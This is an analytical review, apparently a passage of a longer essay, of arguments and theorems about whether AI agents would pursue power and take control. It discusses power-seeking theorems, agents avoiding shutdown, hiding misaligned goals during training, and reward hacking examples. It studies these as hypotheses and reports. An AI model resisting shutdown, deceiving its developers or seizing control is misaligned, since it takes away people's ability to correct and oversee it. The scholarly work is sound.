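When Sia has three or more options, it is more likely to choose acts with predictable results. An act with many possible outcomes usually mixes some that Sia wants with some that it doesn't, so its expected utility tends to be close to average. An act with one certain outcome is more likely to be either the best option or the worst. If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. That square root is 1 for a certain outcome and 1/2 for four equally likely ones.

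The bias towards predictable acts can be small. In Gallow's example with three possible acts, the hypothetical agent Sia chooses the most predictable act 38% of the time and the least predictable act 29% of the time. Gallow doubts that this bias favours the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, since an agent can hardly predict what it will do after enhancing its own mind.

#### Keeping its desires

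Sia also tends to preserve its desires, the fifth item on the list. Suppose it can keep or change them before choosing between A and B. It will choose whichever it now prefers if it keeps its desires, and B if it changes them. There are then three possible results: A with its original desires, B with its original desires, and B with altered desires. If each is equally likely to be the one Sia wants most, it will keep its desires two times out of three. Gallow also describes an exception, a Sia that wants to press a certain button as often as possible and can best do so by giving itself a different desire.

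Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to take the means to any goal it has. The argument works well for an agent that just drops a goal. It seems weaker for an agent that can see the change coming, because that agent still has the old goal while it decides whether to allow the change.

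#### Having more choices later

Finally, Sia prefers acts that allow more choices later. Suppose there are 100 prizes and Sia sees one a day. Each day, Sia can either take the prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. The first prize is the best of the hundred only 1% of the time, so Sia will wait on the first day 99% of the time.

Gallow shows that this can conflict with a preference for survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one complete plan starts with the safe option, and all the others start with roulette. Gallow says that if Sia commits to a plan at the outset, it will be much more likely to play.

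None of the three biases clearly favours getting rid of humanity. A world without people might be more predictable, but the outcome of an attempt to eliminate them would depend on how they responded, which is hard to predict. A world without people might also offer fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on us. Gallow adds that an option can be more likely than some alternative and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either.

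### What the random desires leave out

Gallow had earlier posted a draft of the paper online, titled *Instrumental Convergence?*. One reader objected in the comments that none of his models includes an action, such as acquiring resources or improving technology, that puts an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later. Gallow replied that he was trying to prove things about every decision, not about one model. For any two complete plans Sia could commit to at the start, it is as likely to prefer the first as the second. The reader answered that this doesn't settle the matter, because any two complete plans can be evenly matched even when nearly all the best plans start with the same action.

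In a simplified version of the reader's example, Sia has ten moves to turn a circular dial with 200 positions. The dial starts at zero, and Sia wants it to finish as close as possible to a randomly chosen target position. Each move turns the dial one position in either direction or leaves it where it is. Sia can instead use its first move to fit a gear, after which each move turns the dial ten positions or not at all.

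The dial is symmetrical, so if two plans finish in different places, each is equally likely to be the better one. No outcome depends on chance, and every first move leaves the same number of plans open, so neither of the biases that Gallow would expect to matter here has any effect. Yet fitting the gear is the best first move for 169 of the 200 targets. Small moves are better for 18, and the two are equally good for the other 13.

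This result depends on Sia liking positions near its target almost as much as the target itself, which Gallow's third condition rules out. If Sia's desires for neighboring positions are unrelated, being able to turn the dial further is no advantage. The gear allows 19 final positions and small moves allow 21, so the best available position is slightly more likely to be one that small moves can reach.

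Other readers of the draft objected to the third condition, and they seem to be right. Someone who wants a house at 20 degrees will usually be nearly as happy with 19. If we add the modest assumption that agents usually value similar outcomes similarly, actions that increase an agent's control over the world can be useful for most goals after all. Gallow asked critics of his distribution to suggest a better one. Bales and colleagues apply Goertzel's point about actual goals here too, since the goals of future AI systems may be nothing like a random draw from possible goals. This is equally a problem for Gallow's negative results and for anyone who wants to infer danger from what most possible goals would favour.

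### Tarsney's partial defence

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) is the most careful recent defence of the idea that power is a convergent goal. Tarsney, one of the philosophers who reviewed Carlsmith's report, replies to both Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He also studies an agent with random goals, but makes weaker assumptions about them. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one the agent wants, that no set of preferences is ruled out, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything. He does not assume that desires for different outcomes are independent.

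Tarsney defines power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes. In the simplest case, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same options and at least one more. He proves that a random agent is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. Suppose one door leads to a choice between A, B and C, and another to a choice between only A and B. If C is the agent's favourite, which happens a third of the time, it takes the first door. Otherwise it has no preference and picks a door at random. Overall, it takes the first door two-thirds of the time.

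He gets a stronger result when the more powerful position expands the agent's options in every direction. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and extra computing power raises an agent's chance of getting whichever one it chooses from 60% to 70%, with the remaining probability split evenly between the other two. Any agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes would then choose the extra computing power, and would accept some risk to get it. An agent that values the three outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0 would accept a risk of almost 10% of ending up with the worst outcome instead.

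Tarsney uses these results to defend several items that Gallow rejects:

- *Survival.* A dead agent can't influence anything. If a living agent could produce the same result by doing nothing, then survival gives it every option that death would, and usually more.
- *Information.* An agent can always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway, so free information never removes an option. I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, proved a closely related theorem.
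- *Resources.* Money, energy and computing power might help with any goal. Tarsney calls this connection more tenuous because it takes a lot of idealisation to suppose that they help with every goal.

Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make the claim that power is useful true but uninteresting. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is useful only in the way that free birthday candles are. Tarsney admits that his results are fairly elementary but thinks they matter because they imply that agents will sometimes take risks to gain power.

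The main limitation is that real options rarely compare so neatly, because most choices open up some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney therefore considers a looser definition that looks only at the range of an agent's options, not at which outcomes it can produce. Under this definition, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, but not always more likely. Suppose one path gives a 1/2 chance of A, a 1/3 chance of B and a 1/6 chance of C. A second path lets the agent choose between a 1/3 and a 1/6 chance of A, with the chance of C fixed at 1/6 and the remaining probability going to B. The second path offers more options, but C is equally likely on both paths, so the agent's decision depends only on whether it prefers A or B. A random agent therefore takes each path half the time.

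Tarsney concludes that if we define power so that it is a convergent goal, we can't rank all the options an agent might face by how much power they give. So in many situations, we can't use convergence to predict what an agent will do unless we know something about its goals. But he thinks convergence is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense, because an agent that could bring about any outcome would have every option it could have in any other position. Convergence would then be most informative in the case that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about.

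However, this depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes include how the world reached its final state, an AI that seizes control can bring about many futures, but not one in which people stayed in control throughout. An AI that values that future enough has a reason not to seize control. Gallow makes a related point, that an AI calculating the digits of π might prefer to keep calculating rather than repurpose humanity's atoms. These points offer little comfort if AI goals are random, because an agent with random desires would rarely give special importance to people staying in control. They matter much more if training gives AI systems something like human scruples.

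### What it means to promote a goal

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the case for convergence depends on a notion its defenders have not explained. He reconstructs Bostrom's argument as follows:

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
2. Acquiring extreme levels of physical resources promotes almost any goal that a superintelligent agent might have.
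3. So almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme levels of physical resources.

Sharadin accepts that the argument is valid and that its first premise is true. Someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella, but not one full of holes, because that would not promote their goal. He questions the second premise. Some philosophers have explained promotion in terms of whether an act makes a goal more likely to be achieved, and others in terms of how well the act fits the goal. Sharadin argues that accepting either account undermines the second premise. He concludes that arguments from instrumental convergence should not worry us unless somebody produces another account of promotion that makes them work.

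The milk example shows why the meaning of "promotes" matters. Buying a fleet of lorries makes the milk more likely to arrive than doing nothing would, but it only causes a delay compared with walking straight to the shop. Whether an act makes success more likely depends on what we compare it with, and the vague claim that resources are useful doesn't specify a comparison.

This is a good objection to Bostrom's wording, but it is less of a problem for Tarsney, who compares the expected utilities of the options an agent actually has and so needs no separate account of promotion. Even if both premises are true, it follows only that an AI would have *a* reason to acquire resources. Other reasons could outweigh it, just as Thorstad's reasons not to rob a bank outweigh his reason to rob one.

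Sharadin also notes that philosophers have usually drawn reassuring conclusions from the idea that agents with different goals share some reasons for action. On a common reading, Immanuel Kant argued that people with limited abilities will sometimes need help whatever their goals are, and so have reason to want a world where people help each other. AI systems might similarly have reason to cooperate with us. Bostrom answers that a machine calculating π would cooperate only until it expected to get more digits by destroying us. Kant's argument is about agents with limited abilities, so it is less reassuring about an agent that no longer needs anyone's help.

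### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon also object that the argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. As Bales and colleagues explain, Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis for instrumental reasoning, which is skill at finding the best means to a given end. Müller and Cannon accept that this kind of intelligence might be compatible with any goal. But they expect a fully intelligent machine to reflect on its goals and improve them. They say that only an AI with this richer kind of intelligence would threaten humanity, and that the orthogonality thesis is false of this kind.

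Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, has replied to them in defence of the standard argument. One way to resist the objection is to deny that a dangerous AI needs the richer kind of intelligence. Carlsmith's first premise doesn't mention it, and a system could meet his conditions without evaluating whether its goals were worth having.

The other reply is that reflection would not lead an AI to better goals. An agent needs a standard to evaluate its goals, and its only standard may be the goals it started with. A machine whose only goal is to calculate π could understand every argument in ethics, and use that understanding to predict what people will do, but still conclude that changing its goal would mean calculating fewer digits. This reply fails if some moral truths motivate anyone who understands them, but that view is controversial in ethics, and Müller and Cannon would need to defend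 it.

### Whether other values would restrain an AI

Defenders can accept everything Thorstad says about the bank and still ask whether an AI would have scruples like his. He would leave the money alone because he cares more about other things, and those things count against robbery in particular. An AI's other values would restrain it only if they, too, outweighed what it could gain by seeking power and counted against seeking it.

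Thorstad himself describes two ways they might not be strong enough. An agent shows *catastrophic underweighting* if it gives far too little weight to the harm of some kinds of human disempowerment. It shows *rapid swamping* if it values some other goal so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm of disempowering people.

An AI with mostly decent values could still take control if it had enough to gain. Suppose it assigns a value of 1 to each disease it cures and −1,000 to permanently disempowering humanity. If taking control were certain to succeed and would let it cure 800 more diseases, it would refrain. If it could cure 1,200 more, it would take control. A larger penalty or a cap on the total value of cures would prevent this, but developers would have to choose numbers that still worked when the AI had far more to gain than it ever had in training. The bank robbery example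 avoids this difficulty because Thorstad could gain no more than the money in the bank.

Strong values can also be the wrong ones. An AI with an overwhelming aversion to killing people, but none to controlling them, could carry out a bloodless takeover without violating any of its values. Bales and colleagues suggest that a powerful AI whose motives differed even slightly from ours might be dangerous in the same way as the genies and golems of folklore, which grant a wish literally and ruin the person who made it.

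Thorstad uses the example of an AI that cares slightly too much about green tea to argue that slight misalignment is not enough to cause a catastrophe, and he expects broadly trained systems to avoid catastrophic errors. Tarsney defends the claim that most goals would give an AI reason to seek power, but he is unsure how much weight to give the overall argument because he thinks it is unclear whether undesirable tendencies will be hard to train out.

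Whether a slight error is harmless depends on the kind of error. If the penalty in the example were 990 instead of 1,000, the AI would behave differently only when the number of extra cures was between the two. If the AI had no aversion at all to taking control, it would do so for any gain. Yet developers might not notice the omission, because a system that never gets the chance to take control behaves the same way with or without the aversion.

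## What theorems about power-seeking prove

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents would tend to seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) proves the best-known theorem, which shows that in many environments, for most goals, an agent does best by keeping its options open, and this often means avoiding shutdown. Thorstad doesn't dispute the mathematics but argues that it fails to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents would go as far as permanently disempowering humanity.

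### The model and the theorem

The model has a finite number of states, such as positions in a maze. At each step, the agent takes an action that moves it to another state or keeps it where it is. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent collects that number for each step it spends there.

A discount rate, γ, sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so if γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 when it is one step away and 8.1 when it is two steps away. A patient agent has a γ close to 1. An optimal agent follows whichever plan has the highest total discounted reward.

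Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from state s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. The discounts on all the later steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining total into a weighted average of future rewards. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the others. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such reward. A junction where the agent can choose any of three states to stay in has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such rewards.

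The theorem also defines "most" in terms of permutations, which are the different ways of assigning a given list of rewards to the states, one to each state. "Most" reward functions favour one action over another if, for every list of rewards, the first action is best in at least as many permutations as the second.

Suppose an agent can go left or right, and each direction leads to states it cannot reach any other way. If everything it could do on the left has a copy on the right once we relabel the states, then most reward functions favour going right, whatever the discount rate. Turner and colleagues also prove a version for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Such agents tend not to settle permanently in any one particular state, so they tend to avoid shutdown, which is a state they can't leave.

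### A small case

In a simple example, a patient agent can either shut down permanently or go to state A, B or C and stay there. The four options have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and the agent will choose the one with a reward of 4.

There are 24 ways to assign the rewards. Shutdown gets the highest reward, 4, in six of them, because the other three rewards can go in any of six orders. In the remaining 18, the best state is A, B or C, so the agent stays on. Each assignment that favors shutdown can be turned into three that don't by swapping shutdown's reward with A's, B's or C's. These swaps never produce the same assignment twice, so the agent stays on in three assignments for every one in which it shuts down. Any four distinct numbers would give the same result.

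But state A is also best in only six permutations, so the agent avoids settling in A just as often as it avoids shutdown. In this example, the agent usually avoids shutdown only because there are three other states that could be best.

The agent's patience matters too. Suppose it has to cross a hallway to reach A, B or C. If γ is close to 0, its choice depends only on the next step, so it compares the hallway's reward with shutdown's. Each is higher in half of the permutations.

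Turner and colleagues apply the long-run version to Pac-Man. Dying leads to a single "game over" state, whereas a living player has thousands of ways to carry on. Most reward functions therefore favour not dying immediately, even though few resemble the game's scoring.

An action can lead to more power without being the best choice for most goals, so the result is not true by definition. In one of the paper's examples, an action leading to a state with power 3/4 is best for only a third of random reward functions, while an action leading to a state with power 2/3 is best for the rest. The more powerful state gives access to everything the other does plus an extra option, but going there is a detour for an agent that doesn't need that option.

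### From avoiding shutdown to taking control

Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering anyone. An agent that wanted to take over would have a reason to resist shutdown, but an agent could also resist shutdown without wanting to take over. The theorem might therefore help to explain why people could not stop a dangerous system, but it doesn't show that AI systems would be dangerous.

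Turner and colleagues say their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They conjecture that very patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking disempowers others.

Their definition of power doesn't close the gap, because an agent gains power in their sense by becoming better able to achieve a range of goals, and those goals could include saving whales. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that an agent could even seek power in this sense by shutting itself down, if it regarded shutdown as best. Turner and colleagues similarly observe that if the only reward function under consideration rewards nothing but shutdown, shutdown is the state with the most power.

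The theorem could apply directly to disempowerment, but only if taking control would give the agent a copy of every option it would have had with people in charge, and preferably some more. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner writes that an agent in the real world can bring about far more outcomes if it gains power. This is plausible for an agent that already has control, although Gallow points out that a world without people might offer fewer choices. An agent deciding whether to try for control also has to consider that it might fail and that people would then shut it down, leaving it with no options.

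So this objection succeeds. But a proof that trained systems would resist shutdown would still matter for Carlsmith's premise that failures could grow into permanent disempowerment, because shutdown is one of the main ways people could correct a dangerous system.

### Dreamland

Thorstad next imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states where the agent might count sheep. It can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. He says only that Dreamland should be large enough. If it has nine states, for example, and A, B and C are still available, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 9 cases out of 12. The counting that favoured avoiding shutdown now favours going to Dreamland.

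Defenders of the theorem face a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, they must also accept that developers have an easy way to make AI safe. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them similarly, they are no longer just counting states. In that case, the fact that the model represents shutdown as a single state doesn't show that agents will avoid it.

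We shouldn't expect Dreamland to work as a safety measure, because an AI trained to write software would have no reason to care whether it had counted 40 sheep or 41. But the other half of the dilemma is a serious problem, because the result depends on how finely we divide the possibilities.

| States that amount to being shut down | Other states | Share of permutations in which a shutdown state is best |
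|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 3 | 75% |
| 1 | 30 | 3% |
| 90 | 30 | 75% |

Someone could get from 25% to 3% in these rows just by describing A, B and C in ten times as much detail, without changing anything about the agent or the world. So the percentages are not probabilities that a real system would avoid shutdown, unless there is an independent reason to prefer one description.

A defender could say that we should distinguish states only if the agent might care about the difference. Developers train AI systems to do things in the world, and a system can't do them once it has been shut down. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, in a line that Tarsney cites, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. This is a better reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown than the counting argument, and Dreamland doesn't refute it. But it relies on an assumption about what the agent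 wants. A robot that wants the coffee delivered but also wants to obey the person who ordered it may well switch itself off when told to.

### Permuted values and likely values

Even if everyone agreed on how to count states, we could not infer from the count which values an AI is likely to have. An agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. Thorstad suggests that the theorem is worrying only if slightly different training could easily have given permuted values to an agent that accepts shutdown.

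He compares this to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. If he values helping at 1 and robbing at −100, swapping the two values would make him prefer robbery, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have ended up like that. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 permutations of the values. Helping is best in six of them and a crime is best in the other 18, as in the shutdown case. Yet nobody would conclude that he has a 75% chance of committing a crime.

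Turner and colleagues anticipate this objection. They note that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't reward bad kinds of power-seeking. This last claim may be true, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

The example of the old lady is less convincing as evidence that AI will have good values. Thorstad's values came from a human upbringing and a human brain, and he has had many opportunities to help or harm people. He argues that a superintelligent agent would conclude that it should shut down rather than disempower humanity even if its training data and capacity for moral learning were far from perfect. But an agent could know that it should shut down without wanting to. Its values about seizing control could also be wrong without affecting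 its behaviour in training, where it never gets a real chance to seize control.

### Trained agents

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) base a theorem on that possibility in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that the agent ends up with a goal from the "training-compatible goal set", which contains every reward function that would make the agent's behaviour in training optimal.

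They give an example from CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" led to the same behaviour, and both goals were compatible with the training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

In the theorem, an agent faces a new situation where it can shut down or continue to other states, none of which it visited in training. Swapping the rewards of these states doesn't change its behaviour in training, so every goal produced by a swap is still compatible with that training. By the same swapping argument as before, if a sufficiently patient agent can reach n states that it could keep returning to, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. This minimum is 75% for three such states and 99% for 99.

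This partly answers Thorstad, because it keeps everything the agent learned in training fixed and permutes only what training left open. But the proof needs several further assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list, including that no reward is negative. In their model, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect some other rewards repeatedly. With γ = 0.99, a reward collected at every step adds up to 100 times its size, so for shutdown to be best, its reward must be at least 100 times as large as any the agent could collect at every step. If every reward were negative, the same arithmetic would favour shutdown, since receiving a reward of −1 once is better than receiving it at every step. The original theorem avoids this problem because the agent continues to collect a reward after shutting down.

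They also assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, but their own example suggests otherwise. If the CoinRun agent had acquired random rewards for unfamiliar states, it might have stopped at some arbitrary place on the screen. Instead, it ran to the end of the level, where it had always been rewarded in training. This is evidence that training can produce the wrong goal, but also that the wrong goal will probably be related to what the developers rewarded. We would need to know how often goals of that kind favour resisting shutdown, and we can't learn that by counting all the compatible goals.

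In Turner's later work, the relevance of his theorem depends on how training works. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, point out that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. They replace optimality with a weaker condition, that changing a system's settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. If more outcomes require power than don't, more settings will lead the system to seek power than won't.

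This extends the theorem to many more kinds of decision-making, but the settings are still things like reward functions, and a reward function is not the same as a goal. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that different rewards would train different internal goals into an agent, but they label this as speculation in a passage that Thorstad quotes. In his thesis, Turner applies the prediction of power-seeking to trained systems only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". Krakovna and Kramar cite his 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, for the point that an agent may not learn to optimise its training reward. If it doesn't, a result about most reward functions does not show that most trained agents would seek power.

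### Taking resources from people

An older theorem comes closer to the feared outcome because it deals with taking resources. Thorstad discusses it in his 2024 working paper but leaves it out of the 2026 article. Its authors, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, imagined a universe divided into regions. An agent moves resources between them and tries to maximise the total value of all the regions over time. They proved three things about a region that yields more resources than the agent puts in:

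- If the agent doesn't care what happens in the region, it loses nothing by exploiting it.
- If it could also use the extra resources to gain something elsewhere, every optimal plan extracts resources from the region.
- If it does care about the region, but only up to some limit, it will still extract resources whenever the gain elsewhere exceeds that limit.

They illustrated this with a "Bit Universe", in which each region consists of ones, zeros and Xs. The agent gains a unit of energy by permanently turning a one into an X, and can use that energy to turn a zero into a one. Its goal is to have as many ones as possible, with ones in some regions counting more than ones in others. If a one is worth 1 in the region where people live and 3 elsewhere, then destroying a one in the human region provides the energy to create one worth three times as much. The agent will therefore keep destroying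 ones in the human region until none are left there or no zeros are left elsewhere.

Thorstad points out that the weights are inputs to the model. Developers could give the human region the highest weight, and the agent would then move resources into it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply in effect that human preferences are complicated and that a powerful agent would probably not satisfy them, but their theorems don't establish this. As Thorstad says, we already knew that an agent that cares nothing for people will treat them badly.

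The result about agents that do care is more useful, and it generalises the example of the AI that would take control to cure enough diseases. Thorstad replies that philosophers have long proposed ways to limit such trade-offs, including capping the value of any gain and ruling out certain acts altogether. He also suggests multiplying the value of each act by the probability that people would judge it not to be catastrophic. This would not be reliable by itself, because an act worth a million with a 1% chance of being acceptable would still count as 10,000 and beat a safe act worth 5,000. His alternative is to ignore any act whose probability of being acceptable falls below some threshold, which avoids this problem but relies on the agent to estimate the probability accurately.

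The working paper also criticizes these models for treating AI as a "wise fool", clever enough to defeat humanity but simple enough to describe with basic reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. This objection is weaker, because the models represent what an agent prefers, not how it thinks. Turner's thesis also extends the result to any decision-making that depends on the expected utility of outcomes. A very sophisticated agent could fit that description, though not one that refused to do certain things whatever the outcome. Whether AI systems will refuse in this way depends on how people train them.

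### What a theorem would have to assume about training

Suppose training gives an agent the intended goal, which includes accepting shutdown, 99% of the time. Otherwise, the agent gets a random goal from the compatible set, three-quarters of which favour avoiding shutdown. The probability that it avoids shutdown is then 0.01 × 0.75, or 0.75%. If training succeeds only half the time, the probability is 37.5%. The three-quarters from the theorem is the same in both cases, so the fifty-fold difference comes entirely from the assumption about how often training succeeds.

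To support a forecast of catastrophe, a theorem would have to assume that training produces agents with fairly stable goals, which they keep pursuing in new kinds of situations. It would need a probability for each kind of goal, based on how training works and not on how many goals are possible. It would have to give substantial probability to goals that an agent could better achieve by trying to take control of humanity than by leaving people in charge, after allowing for the chance of failure. Enough of those goals would also have to survive the developers' attempts to find and remove them.

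*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contains an informal argument for part of this. An agent with misaligned goals might behave well in training because it expects its supervisors to penalise anything else. The high rewards it earned would then reinforce the misaligned goals that motivated its good behaviour. Once it recognised that training was over, it would seek power more openly.

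This explains how training could preserve misaligned goals in an agent that already had them. The paper argues separately that such goals are likely to develop. But an agent that behaved equally well because it had decent goals would earn the same rewards, so training would reinforce those goals too. Which kind of agent emerges therefore depends on things the rewards don't determine, such as which goals are easier to learn and which appear first. Researchers can investigate these aspects of real training processes by experiment.

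## Whether observed misbehaviour supports a forecast of catastrophe

Many people who expect AI to seek power rely less on theorems than on experience. Developers already build AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended, and the same kind of mistake in a far more capable system might be disastrous. Thorstad calls this the argument from misalignment and gives it two premises:

1. *Misaligned Deployment.* Humanity will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned AI agents.
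2. *Misaligned Disempowerment.* Misaligned agents would probably pursue certain things, such as power, so far that success would permanently disempower humanity and cause an existential catastrophe.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is supposed to follow from these two premises.

### How agents acquire the wrong goals

One cause of misbehaviour is a badly chosen reward. Developers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they reward something easier to measure. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. Stuart Russell imagines a much worse case, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives everyone tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

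An accurate reward can also teach the wrong goal, as it did when the CoinRun agent ran past the coin to the end of the level. In a similar experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, in levels with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to levels with many keys and few chests, it collected keys it had no use for. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain that rewarding an agent for reaching a goal also rewards it for taking the usual means to that goal, so it may come to want the means for their own sake. They find this disturbing because power is a means to many goals. An agent trained this way might want power without working out that power is useful.

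Developers might also fail to notice the error. Even cooperative systems are hard to interpret, and a system with the goal of disempowering people would have good reason not to reveal that goal.

### Slight and severe misalignment

The argument works only if "misaligned" means the same thing in both premises. If the word covers any unintended goal, the first premise is almost certainly true, but the second is implausible because many unintended goals are harmless. If it covers only agents that would sacrifice human control to achieve their goals, the second premise is plausible, but the first needs a great deal of support.

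An agent that dangerous would have to care far too little about disempowering people, which Thorstad calls catastrophic underweighting, or far too much about something else, which he calls rapid swamping. He accepts that developers will choose some rewards badly, that some goals will generalise badly, and that some of these errors will escape detection. But he sees no good reason to expect errors that extreme.

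Thorstad thinks Russell's example depends on a system that receives its goal as a crude formula. Modern language models understand a good deal about morality and about what people mean. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a model he describes as far from the best, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. GPT-4o listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research, and it refused, saying its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

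He makes a similar point about the keys. An agent that knows only one game may easily confuse keys with chests, but a model trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. He expects bad generalisation to become rarer and less severe as training covers a wider range of situations. He adds that the known cases are all far less severe than a forecast of catastrophe requires, and that many involve very simple systems.

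### Agents that take instructions in English

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini develop this optimism into an argument about how developers should build AI. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls on a language model to decide what to do, and stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences in files. In a 2023 experiment, Joon Park and colleagues put agents of this kind in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking other residents for their votes.

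An agent that plans in English doesn't need a mathematical formula for its goal. A developer who wants it to win a boat race can write "try to win the race", and it will have no reason to drive in circles hitting targets for points, as one earlier agent did. A developer can also tell it that keys matter only for opening chests, or forbid it to harm people. Its plans are readable, so people or weaker AI systems can check them and stop a dangerous one.

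Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this to the last four premises of Carlsmith's power-seeking report, assuming that somebody has built AGI. They think language agents make alignment difficulty and disempowerment "very substantially" less likely and power-seeking "moderately" less likely. They then try two readings of these words.

| | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
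| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The two results differ by a factor of almost forty, and neither is based on measurement. The table shows that the risk falls quickly if language agents help with three premises at once, but how far it falls depends heavily on how one reads "substantially". If language agents only halved the probability that alignment is difficult and changed nothing else, the risk would still be about 5%.

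The argument also covers only catastrophes in which people lose control of AI. One critic, Yum, worries that aligned systems would be more useful to malicious people. Kirk-Giannini later replied that the original claim was about misalignment, not misuse.

The weakest part of the case is about the language model inside the agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that a future model might have its own goals and slip them into its plans. They reply that the model isn't told that its outputs control an agent, has no information about how the agent works, and does not change while the agent is running. A reader of the version on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, asked them why they said so little about attacks on the underlying model, since an earlier proposal for a similar system had needed burdensome protections against such attacks.

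Their answer fits the agents of 2023 better than later ones. Developers now use rewards to train language models to carry out long tasks as agents. Such a model may know that it is controlling an agent. It may also have learned from badly chosen rewards, so instructing it in English no longer avoids that problem.

### Breeding and natural selection

Others expect dangerous goals because they think AI systems will evolve. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection needs only variation, inheritance, and differences in how successfully the variants reproduce, and that AI systems competing in a market will meet all three conditions. Since natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, he expects it to produce selfish AI.

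Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions. Dogs vary, they inherit traits from their parents, and some have more puppies than others. But people have often killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding, so many breeds are meek and obedient. The result depends on who controls reproduction. People decided to build and release GPT-5; it did not emerge from GPT-4 competing in the wild. Boudry and Friederich describe AI as still domesticated in this sense, though they warn that domesticated AI can be dangerous, since an army might deliberately breed for lethality.

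Boudry and Friederich deny that commercial competition would lead developers to select for selfishness in AI. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. Nuclear power has also become safer despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than either, because it is harder to understand and has many more uses, but they see no reason why this should make developers favour selfish systems.

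An intelligent system might notice what its developers were selecting for and hide its real motives. Boudry and Friederich answer that it would need selfish motives before it had any reason to hide them, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. Natural selection could explain it only if AI systems became slightly more selfish in each of many generations without their developers selecting against it.

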